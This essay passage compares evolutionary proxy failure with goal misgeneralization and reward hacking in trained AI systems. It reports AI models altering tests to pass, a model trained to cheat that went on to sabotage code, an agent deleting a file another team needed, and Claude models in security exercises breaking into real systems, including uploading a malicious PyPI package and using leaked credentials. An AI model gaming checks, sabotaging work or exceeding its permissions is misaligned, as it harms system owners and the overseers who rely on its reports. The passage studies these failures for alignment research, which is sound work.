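So far, the comparison has treated the link between proxies and fitness as fixed within ancestral conditions. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that pursuing a proxy tends to weaken its link to the goal. They call this "proxy failure", although it is often only partial.

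Their opening example is from Hanoi in 1902, when French officials tried to reduce the rat population by paying for dead rats, and later for their tails. People brought in thousands of tails, but tailless rats soon appeared in the city, and some people bred rats for the reward. When the programme ended, the breeders released their rats. The number of tails had seemed a reasonable measure of success until people could earn money by producing them.

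According to John and colleagues, proxies are hard to avoid because the goal may be impossible to observe directly, nobody can foresee every consequence of an act, and choosing consistently among many options requires a common scale. A proxy comes under pressure to diverge from its goal when someone or something benefits from producing more of the proxy and there are ways to produce it that do not serve the goal equally well. This does not require any intention to cheat, since random mutations can also produce such shortcuts.

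Opossums may be an example of a test of quality failing without any new environment. A mother can give birth to more young than she has teats, and the newborns have to crawl to her pouch and attach themselves. In 1920 Carl Hartman reported 18 newborns competing for 13 teats. John and colleagues interpret the race as a test of the newborns' quality. It favours those that put more of their growth into strong forearms, so a less healthy newborn can beat a healthier one. The example assumes that the race evolved because it selects healthy young.

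John and colleagues apply the same idea to drives, which they treat as proxies for passing on genes. But selection acts on the number of gene copies, not on how well an animal satisfies its drives, so a mutation that satisfied hunger without feeding the animal would normally disappear. Satisfying a drive is therefore most likely to stop helping an animal pass on its genes where another organism benefits from triggering the drive, as cuckoos do, or where the animal learns an easier way to satisfy it.

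An animal can learn such shortcuts in ancestral conditions. Many primates, for instance, masturbate, which satisfies a sexual drive without producing offspring, but this usually does them little harm. John and colleagues' main neural example is drug addiction. The drug acts directly on the brain's dopamine system, which helps estimate an action's value. Addiction can do great harm, but concentrated drugs are new, so addiction is better evidence of mismatch than of drift under constant conditions.

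John and colleagues also expect proxies to diverge less when the individuals that rely on them are themselves under selection. A female that chose mates by an easily faked colour would leave fewer healthy young than one that used a more reliable sign. Biologists disagree about how well this works. Some assume that lasting signals are usually reliable, while others follow Darwin in thinking that a preference for attractive features can persist even if they reveal nothing about a mate's quality. John and colleagues' argument is therefore a reason to look for inexact proxies in ancestral conditions, but it does not show how much those proxies reduced fitness.

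Having several drives may offer some protection. In their commentary *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) describe each human goal as a different proxy for fitness and argue that the goals approximate fitness better in balance than when a person pursues one to excess, as in addiction. The brain has separate circuits for feeding, drinking and mating, and other circuits that settle conflicts between them.

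The commentary does not test this directly, but Singh and colleagues' simulations fit it. Birds rewarded only for eating got stuck after about one worm, and birds rewarded only for novelty would have eaten worms only while trying new actions. In the box simulation, some rewards led programs to keep both boxes open even more often than the best reward did, but those programs ate less because they did not take the time to eat.

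## Do trained AI systems fail in the same way?

We can only estimate how closely ancestral gulls' drives matched fitness, because nobody counted how often the gulls met round objects that were not eggs. Researchers who train an AI system in a computer game can set how often the proxy and the intended goal require different actions. They can then change that frequency, train the system again and see what it does.

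### Running past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues published the first experiments of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They used CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else scores. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few sequences of moves. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

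When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, "go right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward in every level. In the earlier notation, *α* was zero, so nothing in training had penalized the proxy.

An agent that floundered in the new levels would also score badly, but it would not be pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues therefore ask whether some goal explains an agent's path better than a fixed set of responses does. In a small grid world, they could calculate the probability that an agent was goal-directed. It was 0.9999 for an agent that went to the place where its target used to be, and 0.07 for an agent that had memorized one route and got lost when it started elsewhere. The calculation is impractical for a game as complex as CoinRun,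 so there they had to judge from the agent's behaviour.

Which proxy the agent learned is harder to determine. To test whether it was heading for the wall, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through all 114 times it got there, so it was apparently not aiming for the wall. But a second component of the system, which estimated future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The two components had learned different proxies. Speaking of "the agent's goal" is therefore a simplification, as is speaking of a single goal for a gull that sits down on a red egg and then pecks it.

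The failure largely disappeared when just 2 per cent of training levels had the coin in a random place, and larger shares reduced it further. We would expect this under the generalization reading, since the agent could learn to pursue the coin once some training levels had it somewhere other than the end.

AI agents can also keep relying on a proxy that is imperfect even during training. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze game to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, then repeated the training with the cheese placed at random within a larger and larger region around that corner. The agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

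In another game, agents had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. Chests were twice as common as keys in training, so every key was useful. When the agents were tested with twice as many keys as chests, they still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may learn a proxy like collecting keys because it gives more frequent feedback than the real goal.

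### How rare can the exceptions be?

In the CoinRun experiment, the smallest nonzero share of training levels that distinguished the proxy from the goal was two per cent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who used the mouse and cheese to illustrate an effectively exact proxy, tested shares as low as one level in 100,000. An increase in the share of these levels, from a small *α* in training to a larger *β* afterwards, causes the failure. They call this increase a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift.

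Their first theorem shows that a proxy-follower can pass training if *α* is no larger than the tolerated error *ε*. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, *ε* is 0.01, *α* is 0.005, *β* is 0.9, and a proxy-follower can lose more than 0.5 in a distinguishing level. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.005 on average in training, which is within the tolerance, but can lose more than 0.45 on average afterwards.

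The second theorem is about minimax regret training. An agent's regret in a level is the best average reward any behaviour could earn there, minus the average reward the agent earns. Ordinary training averages over a fixed mix of levels, so rare failures have little effect on it. Minimax regret training looks for the behaviour with the lowest regret when an adversary chooses the mix of levels to make that regret as high as possible.

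An adversary would give the corner-seeking mouse only mazes in which it misses the cheese. The mouse's average regret would then exceed 0.5, far above the tolerance of 0.01, however rare those mazes were originally.

Since the agent can see which maze it is in, it can in principle act optimally in every maze and have zero regret. An agent within *ε* of that standard loses at most *ε* on average in any mix of mazes, including the mix it meets after training. This guarantee covers only mazes the adversary can choose, and the reward must be correct in the rare cases too.

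Real adversaries are weaker. One method samples new levels from the ordinary training mix, estimates the agent's regret in each, stores those with the highest regret and trains the agent on them. If one maze in a thousand has its cheese away from the corner, such mazes accumulate in the store as long as the agent fails in them. A more advanced method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels to create similar ones.

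Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared these methods with standard training in three games. The table shows roughly how common distinguishing levels had to be for standard training to produce an agent that pursued the real goal.

| Real goal | Proxy | Share of distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Go to the top-left corner | 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Go to the dish it usually lies on | 1% |
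| Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

In the game where the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. ACCEL with an exact calculation of regret did best, succeeding in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero.

That calculation required a program that could solve each level perfectly. Without one, the researchers estimated regret by comparing the agent's recent rewards in a level with the highest reward it had earned there. This failed badly in the game with keys and chests, where ACCEL did worse than standard training. Chests were scarce in the distinguishing levels, and the agent seldom did well by chance. Its highest reward in those levels was therefore low, so the method underestimated how much it could still improve.

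The methods also failed when distinguishing levels were too rare to appear in the samples. If training included none, there were none to store. ACCEL could still succeed then, but only if its random changes could move the cheese away from the corner.

By the rough rule used earlier, selection in a population with an effective size of 10,000 can begin to act on a mistake that destroys a whole brood in one nest in 20,000. Standard training in these games left proxies in place even when distinguishing levels were hundreds of times more common than that. Selection has more time, and substantially longer training made standard training slightly more robust in the game with the dish. But selection can use only the mutations that arise, and it usually has no adversary to make rare mistakes more frequent. Cuckoos come closest to being such an adversary, since they do well wherever hosts accept their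 eggs, but they become rarer as hosts improve and never test every weakness.

### Images optimized to excite a network

The CoinRun failure resembles contraception in that both break the link between a cue and the outcome it used to predict. The end of the level looked the same as in training, but the coin was no longer there. The closest counterpart to a supernormal stimulus such as a giant egg is an image optimized to strongly activate a neural network.

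Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, made such images for a network that predicts how a person's brain would respond to a video. One of their targets was the fusiform face area, a region that responds more to faces than to other objects. They calculated how small changes to an image would alter the predicted activity there, changed the image accordingly and repeated this 3,000 times. They subtracted the average predicted activity in the rest of the cortex so that an image would not score well just by raising predicted activity everywhere.

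All five attempts produced face-like features, such as eyes, the ridge of a nose or the outline of a mouth. The strongest image had a predicted activity of 0.339 in the face area, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face. Bladon and Bent call such images "adversarial super-stimuli".

The fourfold difference is less precise than it sounds. The comparison used only one photograph, and another might have scored higher. Zero on the scale means average activity, not none. Random noise scored about −0.02, and measured from that level, the optimized image was about 3.6 times as strong as the photograph. Nobody in the study looked at the image in a brain scanner, so the result is about the network and may not hold for people.

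Even so, the image resembles the egg that the Groningen team built from its results on size, colour and speckling. The team combined a few features by hand, whereas Bladon and Bent could measure how the network would respond to any small change. In both cases the response exceeded any that natural stimuli had produced, and neither selection nor training had tested the response to such stimuli. But the network only predicts brain activity and doesn't choose what to look at, so its response shows overshoot without any goal that could misgeneralize.

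### Cheating that training rewarded

Language models sometimes cheat on a task, for example by altering the tests meant to check a program. Developers call this reward hacking. Its cause may be quite different from that of goal misgeneralization, though the two can look alike because in both the model skilfully does something its developers did not want.

If a developer rewards a model whenever the tests pass, the model can get full reward by altering the tests. This failure can happen under the training conditions because the reward doesn't match what the developer intended. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, had a correct reward, and its score fell when the coin moved. Langosco and colleagues distinguish a model that exploits a badly specified reward, which still scores highly on that reward, from a model whose goal has misgeneralized, which scores poorly.

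The remedies also differ. Adding rare situations to training helps against misgeneralization but doesn't fix a reward function that rewards cheating. Minimax regret would not help either, because a successful cheat already earns the highest possible reward, so its regret is zero.

Natural selection has no exact counterpart to this gap, because it favours whatever leaves more gene copies and has no intention beyond that. The officials in Hanoi who wanted fewer rats but paid for rat tails are a better comparison.

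Current models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8 per cent.

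We cannot tell from these rates which kind of failure the tests found. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Perhaps its training had rewarded it for freeing space even when that harmed someone else, which would be a faulty reward. Or perhaps deleting files was harmless in training because nobody else needed them, which would be a broken link. The agent would do the same thing in either case, so we would need its training records to tell them apart.

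The UK's AI Security Institute faces the same difficulty. The institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, more capable models were not more likely to cheat, and researchers think the cause lies in how developers train and align models. That is compatible with both explanations.

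Cheating also depends on what a model has just seen. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated.

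The agents' training was the same before and after they saw the cheat, so the teammate's example must have caused the increase. The first figure is harder to interpret, because an agent might reasonably read a promise to accept any passing work as describing the task.

We can be confident that a model was rewarded for cheating when researchers set it up. Hubinger (2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and Redwood Research gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and tried to sabotage software, including the code for the experiment.

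Both kinds of gap appear in that model. Training had rewarded it for cheating on the coding tasks, so the cheating came from a fault in the reward. The sabotage occurred in other situations and came from how the model generalized, although it is unclear what single proxy would lead a model to both cheat and sabotage.

### Models that took real systems for simulated ones

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's computers. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

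In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public repository that most people use to install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Throughout the incident, the model mostly described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

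Anthropic had already disclosed three of the incidents in July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It at first thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. The September assessment found this explanation too simple. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly treated new evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its steps.

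Part of this looks like misgeneralization. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that assumed it was in one was usually right. Anthropic suggests that its models may therefore lean towards that conclusion whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying that the website or application was simulated, which was true. The assumption would then have been an almost exact guide to what was harmless in training, but it would be dangerous to rely on it on the real internet.

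But a mistaken belief doesn't fully explain what the model did. Researchers replayed the moment when it was about to commit to the upload and added signs that the internet was real. Its reasoning acknowledged this in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent without the signs, yet it acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of replays with or without them. When the researchers added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model stopped trying to upload the package by its original route, though in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

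Its willingness to press on might have come from rewarded cheating. Anthropic found milder examples of convenient reasoning in training, most often that the tests would not check for a violation. If training had consistently rewarded such reasoning, it should have become more frequent, but in Mythos 5 it fell from 3.4 per cent of episodes early in training to 2.0 per cent late in training. Anthropic did not find a single root cause, and we cannot assign this part of the failure to either kind from the evidence.

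Claude Opus 4.7 failed differently. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and had nearly the same name as the fictional one. When researchers replayed the incident, the model acted against the company in about 69 per cent of cases. Adding a record showing that the company was long established made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the figure to about 23 per cent, and a firmer note in the model's instructions reduced it to zero.

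This fits a case where being able to reach a system no longer meant having permission to attack it. In a properly isolated exercise, a model can reach only what the organizers have put there, so it may attack any system it can reach. That would make Opus 4.7 a good candidate for misgeneralization, but Anthropic has not reported how often its training included systems it could reach but was not allowed to attack.

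Anthropic has evidence that adding such distinctions to training helps. It built some training tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. In these tasks, finishing at any cost and behaving well require different actions, much as getting the coin and reaching the end of the level do when the coin has moved. Anthropic left early versions of the tasks out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy.

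Later, researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it on a broader set of tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, it averaged about 2.8, compared with 5.2 before this training and 4.1 for the released model. The comparison supports the idea that training conditions contributed to the bias, but it does not show whether the extra tasks corrected a misgeneralized goal or offset rewards for cheating elsewhere in training.

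Rewarded cheating is the more likely cause in another of Anthropic's tests. Researchers built a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out earlier in the year on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs. None of the eight production models tested did so. Training had not rewarded the attack itself, so here too the effects of a faulty reward had spread to new situations.

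It is difficult to test whether newer models still mistake real systems for simulated ones. In a simulated version of the security exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

A test in a simulation cannot show whether a model recognizes simulations or assumes everything is one, because either kind of model will conclude that it is in a simulation. To tell them apart, researchers would need to give models access to real systems whose owners had agreed to the risk, and see whether the models stopped.

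## Was fitness missed because of poor generalization or because of complexity?

Writers who warn about advanced AI often treat human evolution as a precedent. For as long as our ancestors existed, selection favoured whatever left more gene copies, yet people invented contraception. If that much selection did not make people want to spread their genes, training an AI system to be helpful may produce one that pursues another goal.

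The generalization reading offers a reply:

1. In ancestral conditions, human drives matched fitness so closely that the difference hardly mattered.
2. Drives and fitness parted only after conditions changed.
3. So the miss shows nothing about how hard it is to instil a complex goal.

The reply also relies on an unstated assumption, that if a mismatch appears only after a change, the change fully explains it.

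Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known pessimists, more or less agrees with the history in this argument but rejects its conclusion. He thinks human behaviour stayed roughly in line with fitness well after farming began, and diverged when contraception and other technologies arrived in a quick burst. But he argues that training hard on an exact loss function (the score that training reduces) does not by itself create a matching goal inside the learner, and his evidence is that humans do not explicitly pursue fitness.

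Yudkowsky describes fitness as a very simple target, and it is simple to score from outside, as a count of gene copies. Building it into an animal as a goal is much harder, because the animal would need some idea of descendants and of how its acts affect them. The complexity reading is about this difficulty, so it is consistent with Yudkowsky's description.

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that selection could link a taste for sugar to an existing reward system far more easily than it could supply a concept of health and the knowledge needed to use it. Samuelson and Swinkels make a similar argument about carrots.

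### Were the drives accurate before conditions changed?

Animals' drives did not always match fitness in ancestral conditions. Reed warblers that accept every egg lose about 6 per cent of their reproduction at the average British rate of cuckoo parasitism. Nobody has a comparable figure for ancestral people.

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* mentions another possible mismatch in an animal's ordinary surroundings. Squirrels have an urge to hide nuts, but a few studies suggest that they lose more than 70 per cent of them, apparently because they forget where the nuts are. If a squirrel needs 300 hidden nuts to survive the winter and finds 30 per cent, it has to hide 1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a squirrel hoarding as part of a plan to reproduce might choose places that are easier to remember.

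Forgetting is a failure of memory, and wanting descendants would not improve a squirrel's memory or help a warbler recognize a cuckoo egg. Mistakes in ancestral conditions are therefore evidence against the poor generalization explanation, but they don't necessarily support the complexity explanation.

Beavers fit the poor generalization explanation better. They plug holes when they hear running water, and they ignored visible leaks that people had made silent. Natural leaks usually make a noise, so the sound could have been, in practice, an exact cue for leaks until people made silent ones.

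### Have people stopped doing what selection favoured?

Kaj Sotala, who writes on AI and psychology, thinks the usual story exaggerates how far people have departed from what selection favoured. He argues that selection has favoured different traits at different times. For example, it favoured light-coloured peppered moths in clean English woods and dark ones in sooty cities, because those colours were harder for birds to see there. On this view, fitness was never a single target that people could miss. We should instead expect people to pursue the things selection favoured, such as sex, children and status, and they mostly still do.

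A critic replied that each colour spread because it helped moths survive and reproduce, so it makes sense to call both the target. Similarly, a program learning a board game may adopt a tactic against weak opponents and drop it against strong ones, even though its training rewards winning throughout.

Sotala concludes, independently of the moths, that people have always balanced several desires and that modern life has only shifted the balance. In a 2022 study that he cites, only 22 per cent of people neither had nor wanted children. Foragers also weighed children against other things. In fieldwork published in 1984, Paul Bugos and Lorraine McCarthy recorded that 54 of 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia ended in infanticide.

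People may still be making the same trade-off, but its effect on fitness seems to have changed. A forager who could carry only one infant may have raised more surviving children by spacing births, but in the Swedish records, smaller families left fewer descendants.

Soares argues that people's love for their children does not make them fitness-maximizers. He imagines an offer to replace someone's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that is better at the enjoyment's original job, such as finding safe places with plenty of food. He says he would refuse, even if accepting would leave him more descendants. This is good evidence that people don't have fitness as their goal, but a forager would presumably have refused too, so it is not evidence that anything changed.

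In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger dynomight separates two ways selection could have failed. It could have divided fitness into the wrong subgoals, or made people pursue the right ones too weakly. Using openly made-up numbers, the blogger scored how strongly modern people pursue seven subgoals compared with their ancestors. Status got 10 out of 10, bodily needs 9.5 and parenting 7, and the average of all seven was 8.2.

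An average may be the wrong summary, since a person who cares about status but not at all about mating or parenting leaves no descendants. If we treat every subgoal as necessary and multiply the seven scores, the result is only 23 per cent. The list of subgoals could also be chosen to fit whatever people still happen to pursue. dynomight tries to avoid this by using a list that psychologists based on how goals relate to reproduction.

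dynomight's main example of bad subgoals is sperm donation. One Dutch donor may have about 1,000 children, far more than any ordinary way of life would produce, but few men feel any urge to do the same. The blogger also gives the opposing view, that donation is an unusual case and birth rates are falling mainly because the desire to be a parent is too weak. Either way, the subgoals survived the change better than their link to fitness did.

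*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that fitness wasn't missed, because human intelligence enormously increased our reproductive success. It adds that if intelligence commonly led species to stop reproducing, we should find traces of earlier intelligent species that died out. This is a fair point about the result so far, but the size of our population doesn't show that our drives still serve fitness well. We could have become numerous because they did so for most of our history.

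### Did selection need a concept of fitness?

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues that selection had almost no chance of giving people fitness as a goal. No ancestral human had the concept, so people did not differ in how much they valued it, and selection can act only on differences. Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that genes can specify a goal involving food or pain with little information, because the senses supply most of what is needed. Nothing that early humans saw or felt revealed the existence of DNA, so their genes would have had to supply the whole idea.

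Yudkowsky thinks such an organism is possible in principle. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, he imagines one born knowing what inclusive fitness is and that eating fatty food usually increases it. If the organism learned that fatty food no longer increased its fitness, it would stop eating fatty food.

Selection seems able to instil a goal more abstract than a taste for fat, such as social status. Eli Tyre points out in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* that people make plans lasting decades to gain prestige in careers no forager could have imagined. They also seek it on internet forums where nobody sees anyone's face. This behaviour is hard to explain if people are drawn only to a fixed list of sights and sounds.

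Steven Byrnes, who studies how brains produce social drives, replied that people may find it rewarding when someone has good feelings about them. The reward could begin with face-to-face contact and spread to similar situations online. He thinks this works for some social goals but not for an arbitrary concept like inclusive fitness. Another problem is that we may define status by whatever people turned out to want. Another reader observed that he did not look for chances to be groomed after learning that grooming is a sign of status in some primates.

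The drive for status therefore weakens the claim that selection could instil only drives for simple sensory proxies of fitness. It doesn't show that selection could have instilled a drive for fitness itself, because people get feedback on their status every day but on their number of descendants only over decades.

The absence of a drive for fitness may also have nothing to do with how hard one is to evolve. If existing drives already served ancestral people almost perfectly, selection would not have favored a concept of fitness, even if a single mutation could have supplied it. Its absence is good evidence of difficulty only if the existing drives caused frequent, harmful mistakes that the concept would have prevented.

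If drives did match fitness in ancestral conditions, their failure to match it outside those conditions is weak evidence about how hard it is to instil complex goals. Yudkowsky's narrower claim still holds, because selection on an exact score did not give people that score as a goal.

### When several goals fit equally well

Poor generalization and complexity can both explain the same failure. When two goals call for the same acts in every training situation, training rewards both equally, and the learner will probably acquire whichever is easier to learn. Researchers call this tendency the learner's bias. A proxy built from cues the learner already detects starts with an advantage over a goal that requires a new concept.

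Suppose, with invented numbers, that a proxy takes 10 units to build and the real goal takes 30. Each kind of exception, in which the proxy leads to the wrong act, requires a patch of 5 units. A learner that acquires whatever takes the fewest units and fits its training would behave as follows. The last column shows a harder goal, which takes 130 units.

| Kinds of exception in training | Cost of the patched proxy | Acquired if the goal costs 30 | Acquired if the goal costs 130 |
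|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | proxy | proxy |
| 2 | 20 | patched proxy | patched proxy |
| 5 | 35 | goal | patched proxy |
| 25 | 135 | goal | goal |

If training contains no exceptions, the learner acquires the proxy over even the simpler goal, and the proxy fails only when conditions change. This is partly a failure of generalization, but complexity also matters because it determines how many kinds of exception the learner must meet before it acquires the goal. The learner acquired a proxy because of the goal's complexity, and that proxy failed when conditions changed.

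Contraception fits this pattern. Either a drive for fitness itself or the absence of the technology would have prevented the failure, so the change in environment can't fully explain it.

Real learners do not compare the total complexity of solutions in this way. Selection builds on what already exists, and a patch may need only one mutation where a new concept needs many. Selection could therefore keep adding patches long after the concept had become the simpler solution.

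Steven Frank's *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* (2026) describes the same problem in biology. Different arrangements of genes or nerve cells can produce identical behaviour in every past environment but different behaviour in a new one. Frank thinks learning tends to reach simple solutions because they occupy more of the space of possible arrangements. In one of his examples, a nervous system might recognize either the exact outline of a rattlesnake or the general features of snakes.

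Recent research on machine learning suggests that very large networks generalize better than smaller ones, and Frank predicts that organisms with more complex regulation should too. This prediction is untested. Even if it is correct, a large system may not learn the intended goal, because a proxy can also be simple and general. For example, "go right" works in every CoinRun level with the coin at the end, including levels the agent has never seen, and the agent doesn't need to recognize a coin to follow it.

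### Ice cream and learning within a lifetime

Robin Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* paraphrases a core claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that how a mind evolved or was trained tells us little about what it will want in other conditions. The best-known example is ice cream. Aliens who knew that humans evolved to like fat, sugar and salt might expect them to love bear fat with honey and salt flakes, and probably wouldn't think of ice cream.

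*And it was surprisingly good* describes serving bear fat this way to a group of bloggers. Six filled in a survey and gave both the bear fat and ice cream an average of 8.5 out of 10. They were volunteers comparing a novelty with their memory of ice cream, so the tie proves little. Still, the aliens might have predicted people's tastes correctly but not which product would fill the shops. A reader added that the aliens could have ruled out bear fat by noticing that bears are hard to farm.

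The example illustrates a reasonable point, that even someone who understands a drive may not foresee what people will make to satisfy it. But it is not evidence of how well the taste for fat and sugar served fitness in ancestral conditions.

AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives sucralose as another of the book's examples. Sucralose suits this argument better because it separates the cue, sweetness, from its benefit, calories.

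Pope objects that evolution did not directly train anyone to want ice cream. Evolution shaped how brains learn and what they find rewarding, and each person's values then develop from experience. A child tastes ice cream, finds it rewarding and learns to want more. If the child's own life counts as the training, ice cream is part of it and nothing has misgeneralized.

For this reason, Pope considers human learning a much better guide to AI than evolution is. He once gave human learning about 60 per cent of the total weight and evolution about 4 per cent, though he later put more weight on experiments with AI systems.

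Human learning also produces goals that differ from the reward. In one of Pope's examples, most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward but killed someone they loved. Pope finds this fairly reassuring, since people keep the values they learned from earlier rewards. The example also supports Yudkowsky's claim that training on a score does not make the learner want the score.

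In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, make a similar case against the evolutionary analogy. They argue that selection can influence a brain only through the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes, and a brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so the genome holds less than one bit for every 10,000 connections. Gradient descent, the usual method of training AI, instead adjusts every parameter in a network directly.

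This important difference should help developers correct any mistake that shows up during training, but it can't help with mistakes that don't. For example, gradient descent had direct access to all the CoinRun agent's parameters, and the agent still learned to run past the coin.

Barnett and colleagues reply that people do get what they train for. Their example is that a child who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will probably come to agree. That is plausible, but the child's conditions don't change. A harder test would be whether the same person still objected after moving to a country full of banks.

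They also object that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is untestable because it makes no clear predictions about systems weaker than a superintelligence. This is a strong objection to the claim that future AI will almost certainly kill everyone, but a much weaker one to the claim that a learner can acquire a proxy in place of its training goal, since researchers have tested the latter in small systems and can vary the conditions.

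### Telling a learned goal from a patched proxy

The two explanations predict different results when a learner meets many situations that distinguish the goal from its proxies. If the learner lacked only the right experience, it should acquire the goal and then also act correctly in new kinds of situations. If the goal is too complex for the learner, it should correct each mistake separately and fail again when a new kind of exception appears.

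Researchers could test this with the scheme in the table, training agents on some kinds of exception and keeping other kinds for the final test. They would repeat the experiment with increasingly complex goals, while keeping the proxy and the number of exceptions the same. If the generalization reading is right, roughly the same variety of exceptions should solve the problem for every goal. Under the complexity reading, agents should need much more variety to learn the harder goals, or fail to learn them at all.

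The CoinRun result does not settle this question, because the few levels that largely fixed the failure all contained the same kind of exception, a moved coin, and a coin is simple to recognize. Variety has also helped evolved systems in some experiments. Frank cites 2008 work by Merav Parter and colleagues in which circuits that evolved under varying environments generalized to new ones. This favours poor generalization as the explanation, at least for problems that circuits of that size can represent.

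American robins look more like a case of patching, since they reject cowbird eggs but accept a blue plaster egg of the right size. However, a robin may be unable to perceive any difference between the plaster egg and its own, in which case selection on its goals would not help.

Even a successful experiment would leave some doubt, because an agent with enough patches could pass any limited set of tests. To be confident, researchers would have to see it handle a wide range of new situations, and perhaps examine the network to check whether one mechanism handled them all.

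### What each reading implies for AI

If evolution missed fitness mainly because of poor generalization, developers should train AI systems on many situations in which the likely proxies and the intended goal require different actions. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of a chatbot that could learn either to do what helps people or to do what makes them say it is helpful, two goals that ordinary training may not separate.

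A flattering answer that harms the user can please them without helping them. Ratings can reflect this difference only if the people rating the answers notice the harm. If flattery misleads the raters too, they will reward the proxy, pleasing the user, in the cases that could have exposed it, so the fault will lie in the reward.

Some shift between training and use may be unavoidable. Yudkowsky and Soares, as Barnett and colleagues quote them, distinguish the time before an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone from the time after. Methods that developers can test only in the first period have to work in the second. AI Frontiers describes their book's concern with a system that has more power over its surroundings than it had in training and might discover, for example, that it can make people express happiness by drugging them. Developers can simulate such an opportunity, but they can't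 safely include a real one in training.

Barnett and colleagues doubt there will be a sharp before and after. They compare future AI systems to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. Systems that powerful would make mistakes people could observe and correct, just as developers made chatbots more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

Gradual progress would help if developers could detect each new generation's proxies while they could still replace them. Each small shift would then give developers another chance to find a fault. But if a proxy led to different behavior only when the system could overpower its developers, no earlier test would reveal the problem.

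If complexity was the main obstacle, AI developers may have an advantage over natural selection. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was then about to join Anthropic, points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that early humans had no concept of inclusive fitness, whereas AI models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from human writing early in training. In the invented example, a goal that required 130 units might require only 12 if the learner already had the concept and only had to connect it to its choices. The goal would then be simpler than a proxy patched for a single kind of exception.

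Having a concept does not make a system care about it, as Carlsmith acknowledges. Human writing also contains the concept of seeking approval, so a model may adopt that as a goal just as easily.

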